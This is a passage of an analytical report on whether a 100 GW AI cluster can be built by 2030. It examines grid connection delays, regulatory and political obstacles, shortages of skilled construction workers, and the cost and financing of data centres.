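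Most data centres on private land don't need a federal impact statement. Those that generate their own power need an air permit, usually from a state agency, and local zoning approval. Environmental review is therefore a greater obstacle to the lines and pipelines that supply a cluster than to its buildings.

### Why it takes so long, and what the delays protect

A developer needs approval from several bodies, and a refusal by any one of them can stop the project. Towns consider noise and land use, state environmental agencies consider pollution, and grid operators consider whether the power supply will stay reliable. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while the states control where a data centre goes and what its local utility may charge.

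Sharing the cost of grid upgrades causes further delay. When one power plant withdraws, the others must pay more, so some may withdraw too, and engineers have to repeat the studies. Heidari finds that withdrawals in all seven regional grids come in bursts much larger than chance would produce. That pattern alone doesn't prove that one withdrawal causes the next, since a payment deadline or a change in subsidies could also drive out many projects at once. In four of the seven regions, projects that entered the queue together tended to leave together, though only by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. The direct evidence on cost is stronger. Projects that withdrew faced average connection costs of $373 per kilowatt, compared with $73 for those that finished.

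Existing customers have good reason to care who pays for data centres' growth. Arshad reports that Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four American grids and estimated that data centres paid $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. They also estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices by nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth and nearly 20% in part of the San Francisco Bay Area. Household bills rise by less, because wholesale power makes up only 30–50% of them.

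The studies also prevent blackouts. Several times in 2024 and 2025, data centres drawing more than a gigawatt between them disconnected from the grid within seconds. A sudden loss of demand can be as dangerous as the loss of a power plant, because supply and demand have to match continuously. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, responded in May 2026 with a Level 3 alert, its highest level, which it had used only twice before.

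Lack of practice also lengthens the waits. American electricity demand barely grew for about 25 years, and the consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune that utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure." Of the explanations for the delays, this one best fits Hossenfelder's claim that people are slow. Utilities can hire and train more engineers, but most would need more than a few months.

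### New federal rules

On 23 October 2025 the Energy Department directed FERC to write rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large users, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones within 60 days. FERC asked for changes in five areas:

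- faster applications and studies
- protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades
- rules for sites with their own generation
- new services for users who can reduce their demand
- joint studies of large users and the power plants near them

Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law that FERC avoided an immediate court fight over its authority by issuing separate orders (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). The orders don't cover ERCOT, which is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

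Five of the six grid operators asked for more time, and FERC allowed up to 90 days. Most filed their proposals on 16 November (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). PJM, which serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, wants to study large users and new power plants together in a single 12-month process, which it says should be twice as fast as now. But it expects to open the first application window only in late November 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026). The first results would therefore come in late 2028, about three years after the Energy Department's directive, and any new lines would still have to be built.

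The proposals also cover who would pay. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes a plan from SPP, which operates a grid in the central United States. SPP would spread at most $25 million of the upgrade costs for a 1 GW site across all its customers and charge the site for the rest over as long as 40 years. New England's grid operator would require data centres that want guaranteed service to provide new power supply.

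FERC may not accept all of this. On 9 October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut off large users who had not arranged new generation, saying the plan intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Ten days earlier, it had suspended PJM's emergency purchase of new generating capacity for five months, partly because PJM hadn't justified how it would divide the cost. PJM had fallen 6.8 GW short of its requirement in its last regular auction (National Law Review, 2026, *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*). Even without the suspension, the new plants would have had until the 2032–33 delivery year to open.

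In December 2025 the House also passed a bill to speed up permits, the SPEED Act, which would narrow federal environmental reviews and give opponents less time to sue. The bill will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then decide whether to take up permitting again.

### Connecting sooner by accepting cuts

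With a flexible connection, a site gets power before grid upgrades are finished and agrees to use less when the grid is short of capacity. This is possible because the grid has spare capacity outside its busiest hours.

The 76 GW estimate in the last section comes from Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They used hourly demand in 22 grid regions that cover most of the United States to calculate how much constant new demand each could add without exceeding its existing seasonal peaks. If new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption, equal to about 22 hours at full power, the regions could take another 76 GW. They could take 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%.

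On these figures, existing power plants could supply the American part of a 100 GW world fleet if it gave up a very small share of its electricity use. But Norris and colleagues did not model limits on individual transmission lines, and the line to a particular site can be full even when the region has spare power plants. The 76 GW is also spread across many regions, so it would help a fleet or a widely spread cluster much more than a single campus.

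Grid operators' terms are also stricter than an occasional brief cut in power use. PJM would require users of its new services to reduce demand within five minutes. A user that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. SPP offers a temporary connection for up to seven years. It also proposes a service that would be available only where no new upgrades are needed, and would require a site to cut its grid demand to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour, which could happen often. Sites with batteries or their own generators could accept such terms more easily.

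### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections to the ERCOT grid and ordered an audit of every project in the queue. The state could deny grid access to developers who did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on nearby communities (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT also delayed its first batch study, which had started in July. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). It made that estimate in the first week, before anyone knew how long the pause would last.

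In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for these projects. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November and within days approved about 5 GW of gas plants at data centres. One permit allows 620 gas engines, totalling nearly 2.6 GW, for a campus that OpenAI will use. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* estimates that data centres in Texas now hold permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, though having a permit does not mean having the engines or turbines.

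The audit covers more than 400 projects and has over 250 questions. By early December, ERCOT had received answers from 95% of the projects but permission to publish individual answers from only six, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings on 17 December. If it publishes how many projects have land, money and a customer, forecasters will have a much better measure of Texas demand than the 474 GW figure.

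Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centres after she takes office on 19 January 2027. She has said she can't stop projects that already have permits, which gives developers a reason to hurry. Cleanview expects the state to approve another 4 to 8 GW before she takes office.

### Local bans and the November votes

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Other counts differ slightly because they include different measures. A consultancy counted 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio (Fox 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*,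 2026). Ballotpedia counted votes from the whole year, and 46 of the 47 it could call favored limits (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026).

The measures vary greatly in strength, and many are narrower than the bans and halts to planned construction that Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes. The most common type in the Midwest limits a site's electricity demand, usually to 25 MW, which would permit a small data centre but exclude anything useful to a large training cluster. Other measures last only 180 days. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

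Opposition extends beyond these towns. An Annenberg survey in the summer found that 61% of adults oppose new data centres in their area. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that people bring up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocks on a door. Memphis residents have fought over air pollution from the gas turbines at Elon Musk's data centre there.

So far the bans have stopped little construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, while companies expected to open 38 GW by 2027. This is partly because state law often protects projects that already have approval. Developers can also move to a more permissive county, though a ban by a large state would be much harder to avoid. But the count of delayed projects excludes those that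 developers never proposed, and the latest votes will mainly affect sites that would open towards 2030.

### How much of the wait is physical?

A rough calculation separates the two parts for a 1 GW site that needs a new line and whose developer applies in December 2026. It assumes the studies take 12 months, as PJM proposes, or 24 months, which is about the current pace. The developer orders the large transformer once the studies show what the site needs, and the transformer takes 36 to 52 months, as the last section showed. Work on the line proceeds at the same time, on Oncor's schedule.

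| | With studies and approvals | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 12–24 months | none |
| Transformer | 36–52 months | 36–52 months |
| Line, at the same time | 6 months for approval, 30 to build | 30 months to build |
| Total | 48–76 months | 36–52 months |
| Site has power | December 2030 to April 2033 | December 2029 to April 2031 |

Procedure takes a quarter to a third of the total time. Removing all of it would get the site finished before Aschenbrenner's date of about August 2030 only if the transformer arrived quickly. A developer could risk ordering the transformer on the first day, which would cut the longest case from 76 months to 60.

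Procedure seems to account for more of the wait at power plants. A typical plant now takes 5.2 years to go from request to operation, up from under two years in the early 2000s. Procedure therefore accounts for at most three of the five years, or a little over half. The share is probably smaller, because the grid also has less spare capacity than it did and equipment takes longer to arrive. By November 2025, a Texas loan programme for gas plants had lost at least eight projects, which made up about 35% of the capacity first proposed, mainly because their developers had trouble getting both permits and equipment.

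Political delays are the easiest to remove, as the permits issued in Texas in November show, but governments can impose them just as quickly. Developers can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, using existing lines under a flexible connection, or applying early. Most sites that will open by 2028 began the process years ago, so the queues are less of an obstacle to a 100 GW world fleet than the 5.2-year median suggests.

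A 100 GW cluster at a single location would draw more power than all of Texas does at its peak, so its owner would have to build the equivalent of a second Texas grid. If the cluster were spread over 100 sites, it would need 100 sets of approvals, though the owner could seek them all at once. The safest strategy would be to apply for many more than 100 sites and keep those that got power first, but this would add still more duplicate requests to the queues.

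## Workers: surveys and headcounts

A developer with permits and equipment still needs several thousand people to build each large site, and a rich one can hire them within months by paying more than other employers. Building 25 GW a year across the whole industry is harder, because it would require roughly 250,000 to 420,000 workers at a time, and some of the trades most in demand take years to learn.

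| Trade | Work on a data centre or its power supply | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians | Cables, switchgear and the supply to each server rack | 4–5 years |
| Pipefitters and cooling technicians | Pipes, pumps and chillers | 4–5 years |
| Line workers | Power lines and grid connections | 3–4 years |
| Welders | Pipework and structural steel | Months for simple work, years for the most demanding |
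| Commissioning engineers | Testing power and cooling before the chips start work | A degree or trade qualification, then several years' experience |

The first two training times come from *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a September 2025 study by Navin Girishankar and Karl Smith of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The other three are rough and vary between employers. Apprentice electricians spend about 2,000 hours a year on the job, so they add some labour before they qualify, but only fully trained electricians may work on live equipment.

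### From spending to headcount

CSIS estimates that by 2030 AI data centres and their power supply in the United States will require about 63,000 skilled workers beyond the growth that official forecasts already expect, if investment peaks in 2025 and then falls back as it did after the dot-com boom. The estimate rises to over 100,000 if investment levels off around 2028, and to about 140,000 if it keeps growing through 2030. (OODA Loop's *Constraints to Growth Across Exponential Technologies* gives the low figure as 74,000, but the study's own text has 63,000.) The low case already looks wrong, because Fortune (2026) reported in February that five large technology companies expected to spend $700 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion the year before.

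CSIS converts capital expenditure into gigawatts, then multiplies by the labour needed per megawatt. It uses 5 person-years per megawatt for the data centre, 6 for power plants and 0.05 for transmission, where a person-year is one person working for a year. The high case has 50 GW of new capacity. At these ratios, building that over four years would take about 138,000 workers at a time, close to the published figure.

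CSIS first projected 80 GW for the high case, then cut it to 50 because chips are in use only about 60% of the time. That cut is questionable, since electricians have to wire the whole building even if the chips aren't always in use. At 80 GW, the high estimate would be about 220,000 workers.

### What two sites needed

CSIS's totals per megawatt are assumptions, which real headcounts can help check. Crusoe is building a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI. In March 2025 about 2,000 people worked there each day, and Crusoe (2025) expected nearly 5,000. McNevin reports in *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* that the number was 7,000 by November, or about 5,800 per gigawatt. Oracle has since said the project created 9,000 construction jobs, but that total may include people who worked there at different times.

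Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, appears to need far fewer workers per gigawatt. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives a peak of 7,500 construction jobs for 5 GW of computing equipment, or about 6 GW with cooling, which is 1,250 workers per gigawatt of the larger total. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) forecast a peak of 5,000 when the plan was for about 2 GW. The planned capacity has since more than doubled while the expected peak workforce has risen by half, probably because crews will move from one building to the next over more years.

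Scaling up from a peak headcount requires knowing how long the job lasts. The table below assumes that the average workforce is half the peak and that Louisiana takes six years. Abilene takes 2.5 years, from June 2024 to the end of 2026, its completion date according to Converge Digest. If the industry finishes 25 GW every year, the number of people at work at any time is 25 times the person-years per gigawatt.

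| Basis | Peak workers per GW | Years to build | Person-years per GW | Workers for 25 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 5,800 | 2.5 | 7,300 | 182,000 |
| Louisiana | 1,250 | 6 | 3,750 | 94,000 |
| CSIS ratio | – | – | 5,000 | 125,000 |

The CSIS ratio falls between those of the two sites. The result depends heavily on the average workforce. If Abilene's averaged two-thirds of its peak, the first row would rise to 243,000. CSIS's allowance for power plants and transmission adds about 151,000 workers to the table's figures, for a total of 245,000 to 333,000. Some sites would need fewer because they can use spare grid capacity.

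CSIS's estimate of 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, or 0.9 person-years, looks low. Rosendin, the electrical contractor at Abilene, had about 1,800 craft workers there at peak (Bernstein, 2026, *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*). Under the table's assumptions, that is about 1.9 person-years per megawatt, though some of these workers may not have been electricians.

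The allowance for transmission looks much too low. EnergyNow (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that adding 300 GW of American power capacity by 2030 would take another 207,000 transmission and grid-connection workers, plus 300,000 in manufacturing, construction and operations. Applying CSIS's ratios to the same 300 GW over five years would give 360,000 power-plant workers, fairly close to Goldman's 300,000, but only 3,000 transmission workers. At Goldman's ratio, adding 25 GW a year would take about 86,000 grid workers, raising the total to between 330,000 and 420,000.

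Building 25 GW a year for four years would produce the 100 GW world fleet. If Epoch AI's forecast of the fleet's location is right, about half the workers would be in the United States. A single American cluster built at that speed would need the whole workforce in one country, working for one owner. If the cluster were on one campus and had Abilene's ratio of workers to gigawatts, about 580,000 people would be on site at the peak.

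### What employers report

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 60 data-centre executives and 60 power-company executives in the United States in April 2025. Stansbury, Marchese and colleagues report that 63% of the data-centre group, or about 38 people, called a shortage of skilled labour the top challenge. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The question also seems to have covered only workforce problems. When Deloitte asked about obstacles to building in general, power and grid capacity came first, and 72% of all respondents found it very or extremely challenging.

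In September, the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) and NCCER, a training body, released AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), which covers the industry more broadly. Among firms with openings for electricians, 81% had difficulty filling them. Worker shortages had delayed projects at 42% of firms, down from 45% a year earlier, while 29% blamed delays on late electrical equipment. Contractors on data-centre projects named the availability of workers or subcontractors as their most common difficulty.

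The same survey contains signs of slack. Over the previous year, 37% of firms had cut their headcount by at least 5%, while 34% had increased it by at least 5%. In the past six months, 55% had seen a customer cancel, postpone or shrink a project other than a data centre. Of the firms with openings, 88% found them "as hard or harder" to fill, but that headline figure includes the 38% that reported no change.

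Employers know when they can't fill a job, so their answers are good evidence of where hiring is difficult. But several firms may be trying to hire the same electrician, which makes the surveys a poor way to estimate how many workers the country lacks. Contractors' associations also want more public money for training, and AGC asks for it in its survey report.

National totals should be read with similar care. Associated Builders and Contractors, another trade group, says the industry must attract 349,000 net new workers in 2026, but Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) notes that this figure covers all American construction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year, but JLL's *Building tomorrow's workforce today* says these include replacements for people who leave. Electrician employment is expected to grow by only 9.5% over a decade.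 The Washington Post reports that the Bureau expects 10,700 openings a year for line workers. That is far fewer than Goldman's 207,000 grid workers, though Goldman's figure also covers other jobs.

### Why training is slow

An apprentice who starts in December 2026 will qualify between late 2030 and late 2031, after Aschenbrenner's date for the cluster. Training more apprentices also requires more instructors, and the best candidates are experienced electricians. CSIS estimates that electricians with data-centre experience earn $80,000–120,000 a year and instructors earn $50,000–70,000, so the boom makes instructors harder to hire. A training centre with realistic high-voltage and liquid-cooling equipment costs $5–10 million. Many apprentices drop out because early wages don't cover rent in expensive cities. In its high case, CSIS thinks apprenticeship programmes would have to grow by at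 least half by 2030.

Retirements offset part of any increase in workers. About 20,000 electricians leave the American workforce each year, according to KSAT's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders’ need for electricians* (2026). Some retirement forecasts are too high. EnergyNow repeats an NCCER projection that 41% of construction workers will retire by 2031, but only about a fifth to a quarter of them are over 55, so a great many would have to retire before turning 60.

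### Faster ways to find workers

At Abilene, the developer more than tripled the workforce in eight months without waiting for apprentices. Rosendin brought in people from 37 states for its projects in West Texas, and its subsidiary Modular Power Solutions built 60% of the electrical infrastructure off site. In a factory, one crew can repeat the same task without travelling or waiting for other trades. Bernstein reports that prefabrication greatly reduced the labour needed on site, but some of that labour moved to the factory, so the total labour saving is smaller than 60%.

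Travelling crews help one project at the expense of another unless the workers would otherwise be idle. A downturn in office or shop construction can release workers, and the cancelled projects in the AGC survey suggest this is already happening. Licensing can still be an obstacle, though Texas has made it easier since November 2025 for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences, KSAT reports.

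Immigration could add workers faster than training, but American policy discourages it. About 34% of construction trade workers were born abroad, roughly twice the share in the whole workforce, according to The Bond Buyer. In the AGC survey, 29% of firms said immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months, and 16% said their subcontractors had lost workers as a result.

AI may help supervisors plan the work, as Forethought assumes in its first stage of industrial growth. For now, contractors expect it to help most with estimating, documents and scheduling, which would save electricians little time.

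### A shortage, or low pay?

A sceptic would say that an employer who can't find an electrician at $20 an hour should offer more, and unemployment figures give this view some support. ITIF (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the shortage of construction workers in November 2025 at about 439,000. An average of 481,000 construction workers were unemployed that year, according to ThinkSet Magazine, so the total number of people is clearly not the problem. Shortages can exist alongside this unemployment because the unemployed workers may be in a different trade or region from the vacancies.

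Pay has risen, as the sceptic would expect. Data-centre construction pays up to 30% more than other building work, according to ITIF. The gap is much wider in Abilene. TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians* reports that an electrical contractor there could afford about $20 an hour when data-centre jobs offered $35, plus overtime and living expenses. Workers left for the better-paid jobs, and one local builder's electrician lost two lead men and several helpers. By late November 2026, electricians were leaving Abilene for sites that paid at least triple, according to a CNBC report relayed by Voltgrid News. Nationally, 55% of firms in the AGC survey raised hourly workers' base pay by more than they had the year before.

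Higher pay brings workers to a single site within months, as the sceptic says, but across the country it mostly moves electricians between employers until more people finish training. The evidence on pay consists of local offers and employers' answers, so it can't show how quickly electricians' wages are rising nationwide. Still, offers of triple pay suggest that qualified people are hard to find.

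Data-centre owners can afford to keep bidding for workers. Even if every one of Abilene's 7,300 person-years per gigawatt cost $120,000, the top of CSIS's range for experienced electricians, wages would come to about $0.9 billion of the $50 billion that a gigawatt costs, so doubling everyone's pay would add less than 2%. Homebuilders can't afford such raises, so other construction will probably slow down first. Houses around Abilene already take two months longer to finish. Slower homebuilding eventually affects the data centres too, because their crews need somewhere to live. Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026) describes a housing crisis in the city.

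## Money: what 100 gigawatts costs and who could pay

At current prices, a 100 GW cluster would cost about $4.7 trillion, while Aschenbrenner's table lists "$1T+". The AI industry as a whole could plausibly spend that much by 2030, but no single company is close to being able to.

### The price of one gigawatt

Most recent estimates for a one-gigawatt AI data centre fall between $40 billion and $50 billion. Groww, an Indian brokerage, puts the total at $40 billion, and its *Everything that is built around the chips* attributes about 40% of the cost to the building and its supporting systems. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives the figure for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. Dylan Patel estimates about $50 billion. The IEA's forecast is lower. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the agency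 expects $4 trillion of spending to add 120 GW by 2030, or about $33 billion per gigawatt, but a quarter of that capacity is for ordinary data centres, which need fewer expensive chips.

Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* repeats a much higher estimate from an August 2026 interview by Dwarkesh Patel: adding 100 GW a year would cost the industry $5 trillion a year for computing equipment, or $7–10 trillion including power plants and buildings. The larger total includes plants and buildings that companies build early for later chips, so it overstates the cost of the 100 GW itself.

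The table below uses $47 billion. Its split between computers and everything else comes from Alphabet, Google's parent company, which told investors that 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking and 35% on data centres (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The finer shares come from analysts at the brokerage Bernstein (summarised in Techflie, 2025, and in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*).

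| Part | Share | Per GW | 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors | 39% | $18 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Rest of the servers, and networking | 26% | $12 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Generators, transformers and backup power | 15% | $7 billion | $0.7 trillion |
| Cooling | 4% | $2 billion | $0.2 trillion |
| Building, land, other equipment and installation | 16% | $8 billion | $0.8 trillion |
| Total | 100% | $47 billion | $4.7 trillion |

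These shares are approximate, because Alphabet designs many of its own chips and Bernstein based its estimates on an older Nvidia system. It is also unclear whether the $47 billion buys a gigawatt of computers or a gigawatt of total site power. If it buys a gigawatt of computers, a 100 GW site with 77 GW of computers would cost $3.6 trillion.

### Why Aschenbrenner's figure is lower

Situational Awareness prices the GPT-4 cluster at about $500 million for 10 MW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. In the same table, the price falls to roughly $10 billion per gigawatt by 2030. Aschenbrenner assumes that a dollar buys 35% more computing each year but that each H100-equivalent always needs one kilowatt, so a gigawatt gets cheaper as fast as computing does. In fact, newer chips also do more work per watt, so each gigawatt holds more computing and its price has hardly changed since 2022.

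His 35% rate would make the cluster even cheaper than he says. Over eight years, it would cut the price of computing to about one-eleventh, so a cluster with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's would cost about $450 billion instead of $5 trillion. Some of the difference may be due to the need for new power plants, which he expects to raise costs.

A trillion dollars is therefore much closer to the cost of the cluster's computing than to the cost of 100 GW. With the efficiency gains that Epoch AI expects, 100 million H100-equivalents would draw 7–16 GW in 2030 and cost $330–750 billion at $47 billion per gigawatt. A trillion dollars would buy about 21 GW of 2026 equipment.

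Cheaper chips could narrow the gap but not close it. Bernstein calculates that nearly 30% of all spending on AI data centres ends up as Nvidia's gross profit. If Nvidia gave up all of that profit, a gigawatt would still cost about $33 billion. Meanwhile, some prices are rising. Meta blamed more expensive components when it raised its spending forecast earlier in 2026, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

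### What companies spend now

By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected in October 2026 to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects that year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. At $47 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 15 or 16 GW if all of it went into AI data centres, but some of it goes elsewhere. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and much of the rest goes into its shops and deliveries.

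Aschenbrenner's forecast of total spending has held up well. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. The investment bank JPMorgan now expects AI-related capital expenditure to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). Aschenbrenner expected it to keep doubling every year, to $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

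If spending stayed at JPMorgan's plateau of $1.4 trillion a year through 2029, the total from 2026 onwards would be about $4.9 trillion, enough for a world fleet of 104 GW at today's price. A single owner would need much longer. Market forecasts for 2027 have Alphabet spending the most, at $322 billion, according to *KI-Anleihen*, a German summary of a report by the credit-rating agency Fitch. That buys about 7 GW, so Alphabet would need more than 14 years at that rate to reach 100 GW. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. That would buy about 6 GW, if SpaceX can raise the money. Aschenbrenner himself suggests that the 100 GW cluster might take a national consortium.

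### Where the money comes from

Until 2026, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. In the first nine months of that year, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle took in $542.9 billion from operations and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. Spending had not exceeded cash from operations since 2011. The five had already cut purchases of their own shares by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so they can free little more money that way.

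Bonds now cover much of the difference. According to Fitch, the same five companies sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year until 2024, $108 billion in 2025 and $277 billion in 2026 by 11 November. Lenders have started to charge more. A Meta bond issued in early November and due in 2056 paid 2.2 percentage points more than American government debt, about 0.9 points more than a comparable Meta bond in April.

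With a lease, other investors put up most of the money and the technology company pays rent once the building opens. Meta is supplying 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start renting them in 2028 and 2029. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that Moody's, another rating agency, found the five largest companies had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026. They also had $2.8 trillion of other commitments, most of which Moody's doesn't count as debt. About $1 trillion of those commitments is for data-centre leases that haven't begun.

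Suppliers are also helping to finance their customers. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Such support helps a chipmaker keep its sales growing, but if the customer fails, the chipmaker can lose both the orders and the money it put at risk.

Oracle depends on outside money more than most. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from shareholders in its 2026 financial year, according to IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026). Customers such as OpenAI and Meta have promised it $664 billion of future revenue, so Oracle's lenders rely partly on those customers' future earnings.

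### How much the cluster would have to earn

An owner has to recover the price of the equipment before it wears out or newer equipment makes it uncompetitive. A standard formula converts the price into equal yearly payments:

yearly payment = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. Epoch AI, in a cost model for a 1 GW site, sets the yearly payment at 24% of the price for servers and networking and 13% for buildings. The first is equivalent to a life of about five years at a return of 6.4%. Applied to the $4.7 trillion cluster, these rates give:

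- servers and networking: 24% of $3.06 trillion, or $733 billion a year
- buildings and their equipment: 13% of $1.65 trillion, or $214 billion
- electricity: $52 billion, at an average of 71% of full power and Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour

The total is almost exactly $1 trillion a year, before repairs, staff and taxes. Electricity makes up only 5% of it.

The lifetime of the chips matters far more. If servers and networking lasted three years instead of five, the yearly total would rise to about $1.4 trillion. In Epoch AI's model, which uses an older and cheaper Nvidia system, a 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year in the main case, $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. Alphabet assumes in its accounts that its servers last six years. A chip can work that long but earn much less towards the end, because customers will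 pay less for it once newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

The $1 trillion covers only computing. If an AI company spent two-thirds of its revenue on computing and the rest on researchers, sales and other costs, it would need $1.5 trillion of revenue a year. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had combined revenue of about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures from Finance.ua and ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. That is a rate of about $440 billion a year, and much of it comes from computing unrelated to AI.

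### Manhattan, Apollo and the railways

Aschenbrenner defends the scale of AI investment by comparing it with earlier projects. Where he gives a total for a whole period, the table shows the yearly average. The entry for the cluster assumes that its owner spreads $4.7 trillion over four years. It derives the size of the American economy from 华尔街见闻's *科技巨头还能烧多久？*, which puts spending of just over $1 trillion in 2027 at 2.8% of GDP.

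| Investment | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo programme, in their peak years | 0.4% |
| Telecoms companies, 1996–2001 | 0.6% (of 2024 GDP) |
| 100 GW cluster, over four years | 3.3% |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | 4% |

The railways are the best support for his case, because private investors put about 40% of a year's GDP into one technology within a decade. But they were financing a national network owned by many companies, which is closer to a world AI fleet than to one cluster. Investors in the railways and in 1990s telecoms also lost a great deal of money when the booms ended.

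Track and cable could stay useful for decades, but the cluster's owner would have to replace $3.06 trillion of servers and networking about every five years for as long as the cluster runs. This would cost $610 billion a year, which is 1.7% of GDP, or four times Apollo's share at its peak.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are less useful for judging what private companies can afford, because governments paid for both and neither had to make a profit. Aschenbrenner's wartime figures are more relevant to a state-backed cluster. The United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP during the Second World War, equivalent to more than $17 trillion today. A government that thought its survival depended on the cluster could raise $4.7 trillion, but money alone wouldn't produce the turbines and chips it needed.

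### Will the money run out first?

Investors are becoming less patient. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in late October 2026, wiping out $500 billion of market value, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow will cover, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Fitch expects AI spending to peak that year and thinks companies may reconsider their plans for 2028 and 2029. A cluster due in 2030 would need most of its money in those two years.

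The length of the loans adds to the risk. The five companies issued 28% of their 2026 debt for terms of more than 20 years, but the servers it helps to buy last about six. If AI earns less than expected, the companies will still be repaying that debt long after they have scrapped the servers.

The main reply is that revenue is growing quickly, by about 55% in a year across the three cloud businesses. At that rate, their yearly revenue would be $1 trillion higher than now by mid-2029, enough to pay for the cluster's computing. But 55% is hard to sustain at that size, and the companies need much of the new revenue to pay for data centres they have already built. Even Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, who is very optimistic about its cloud business, expects it to take five to ten years to reach $1 trillion of revenue. Cloud revenue also includes payments from AI developers who are spending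 investors' money, so it can rise for a while before anyone knows whether the final customers will pay enough.

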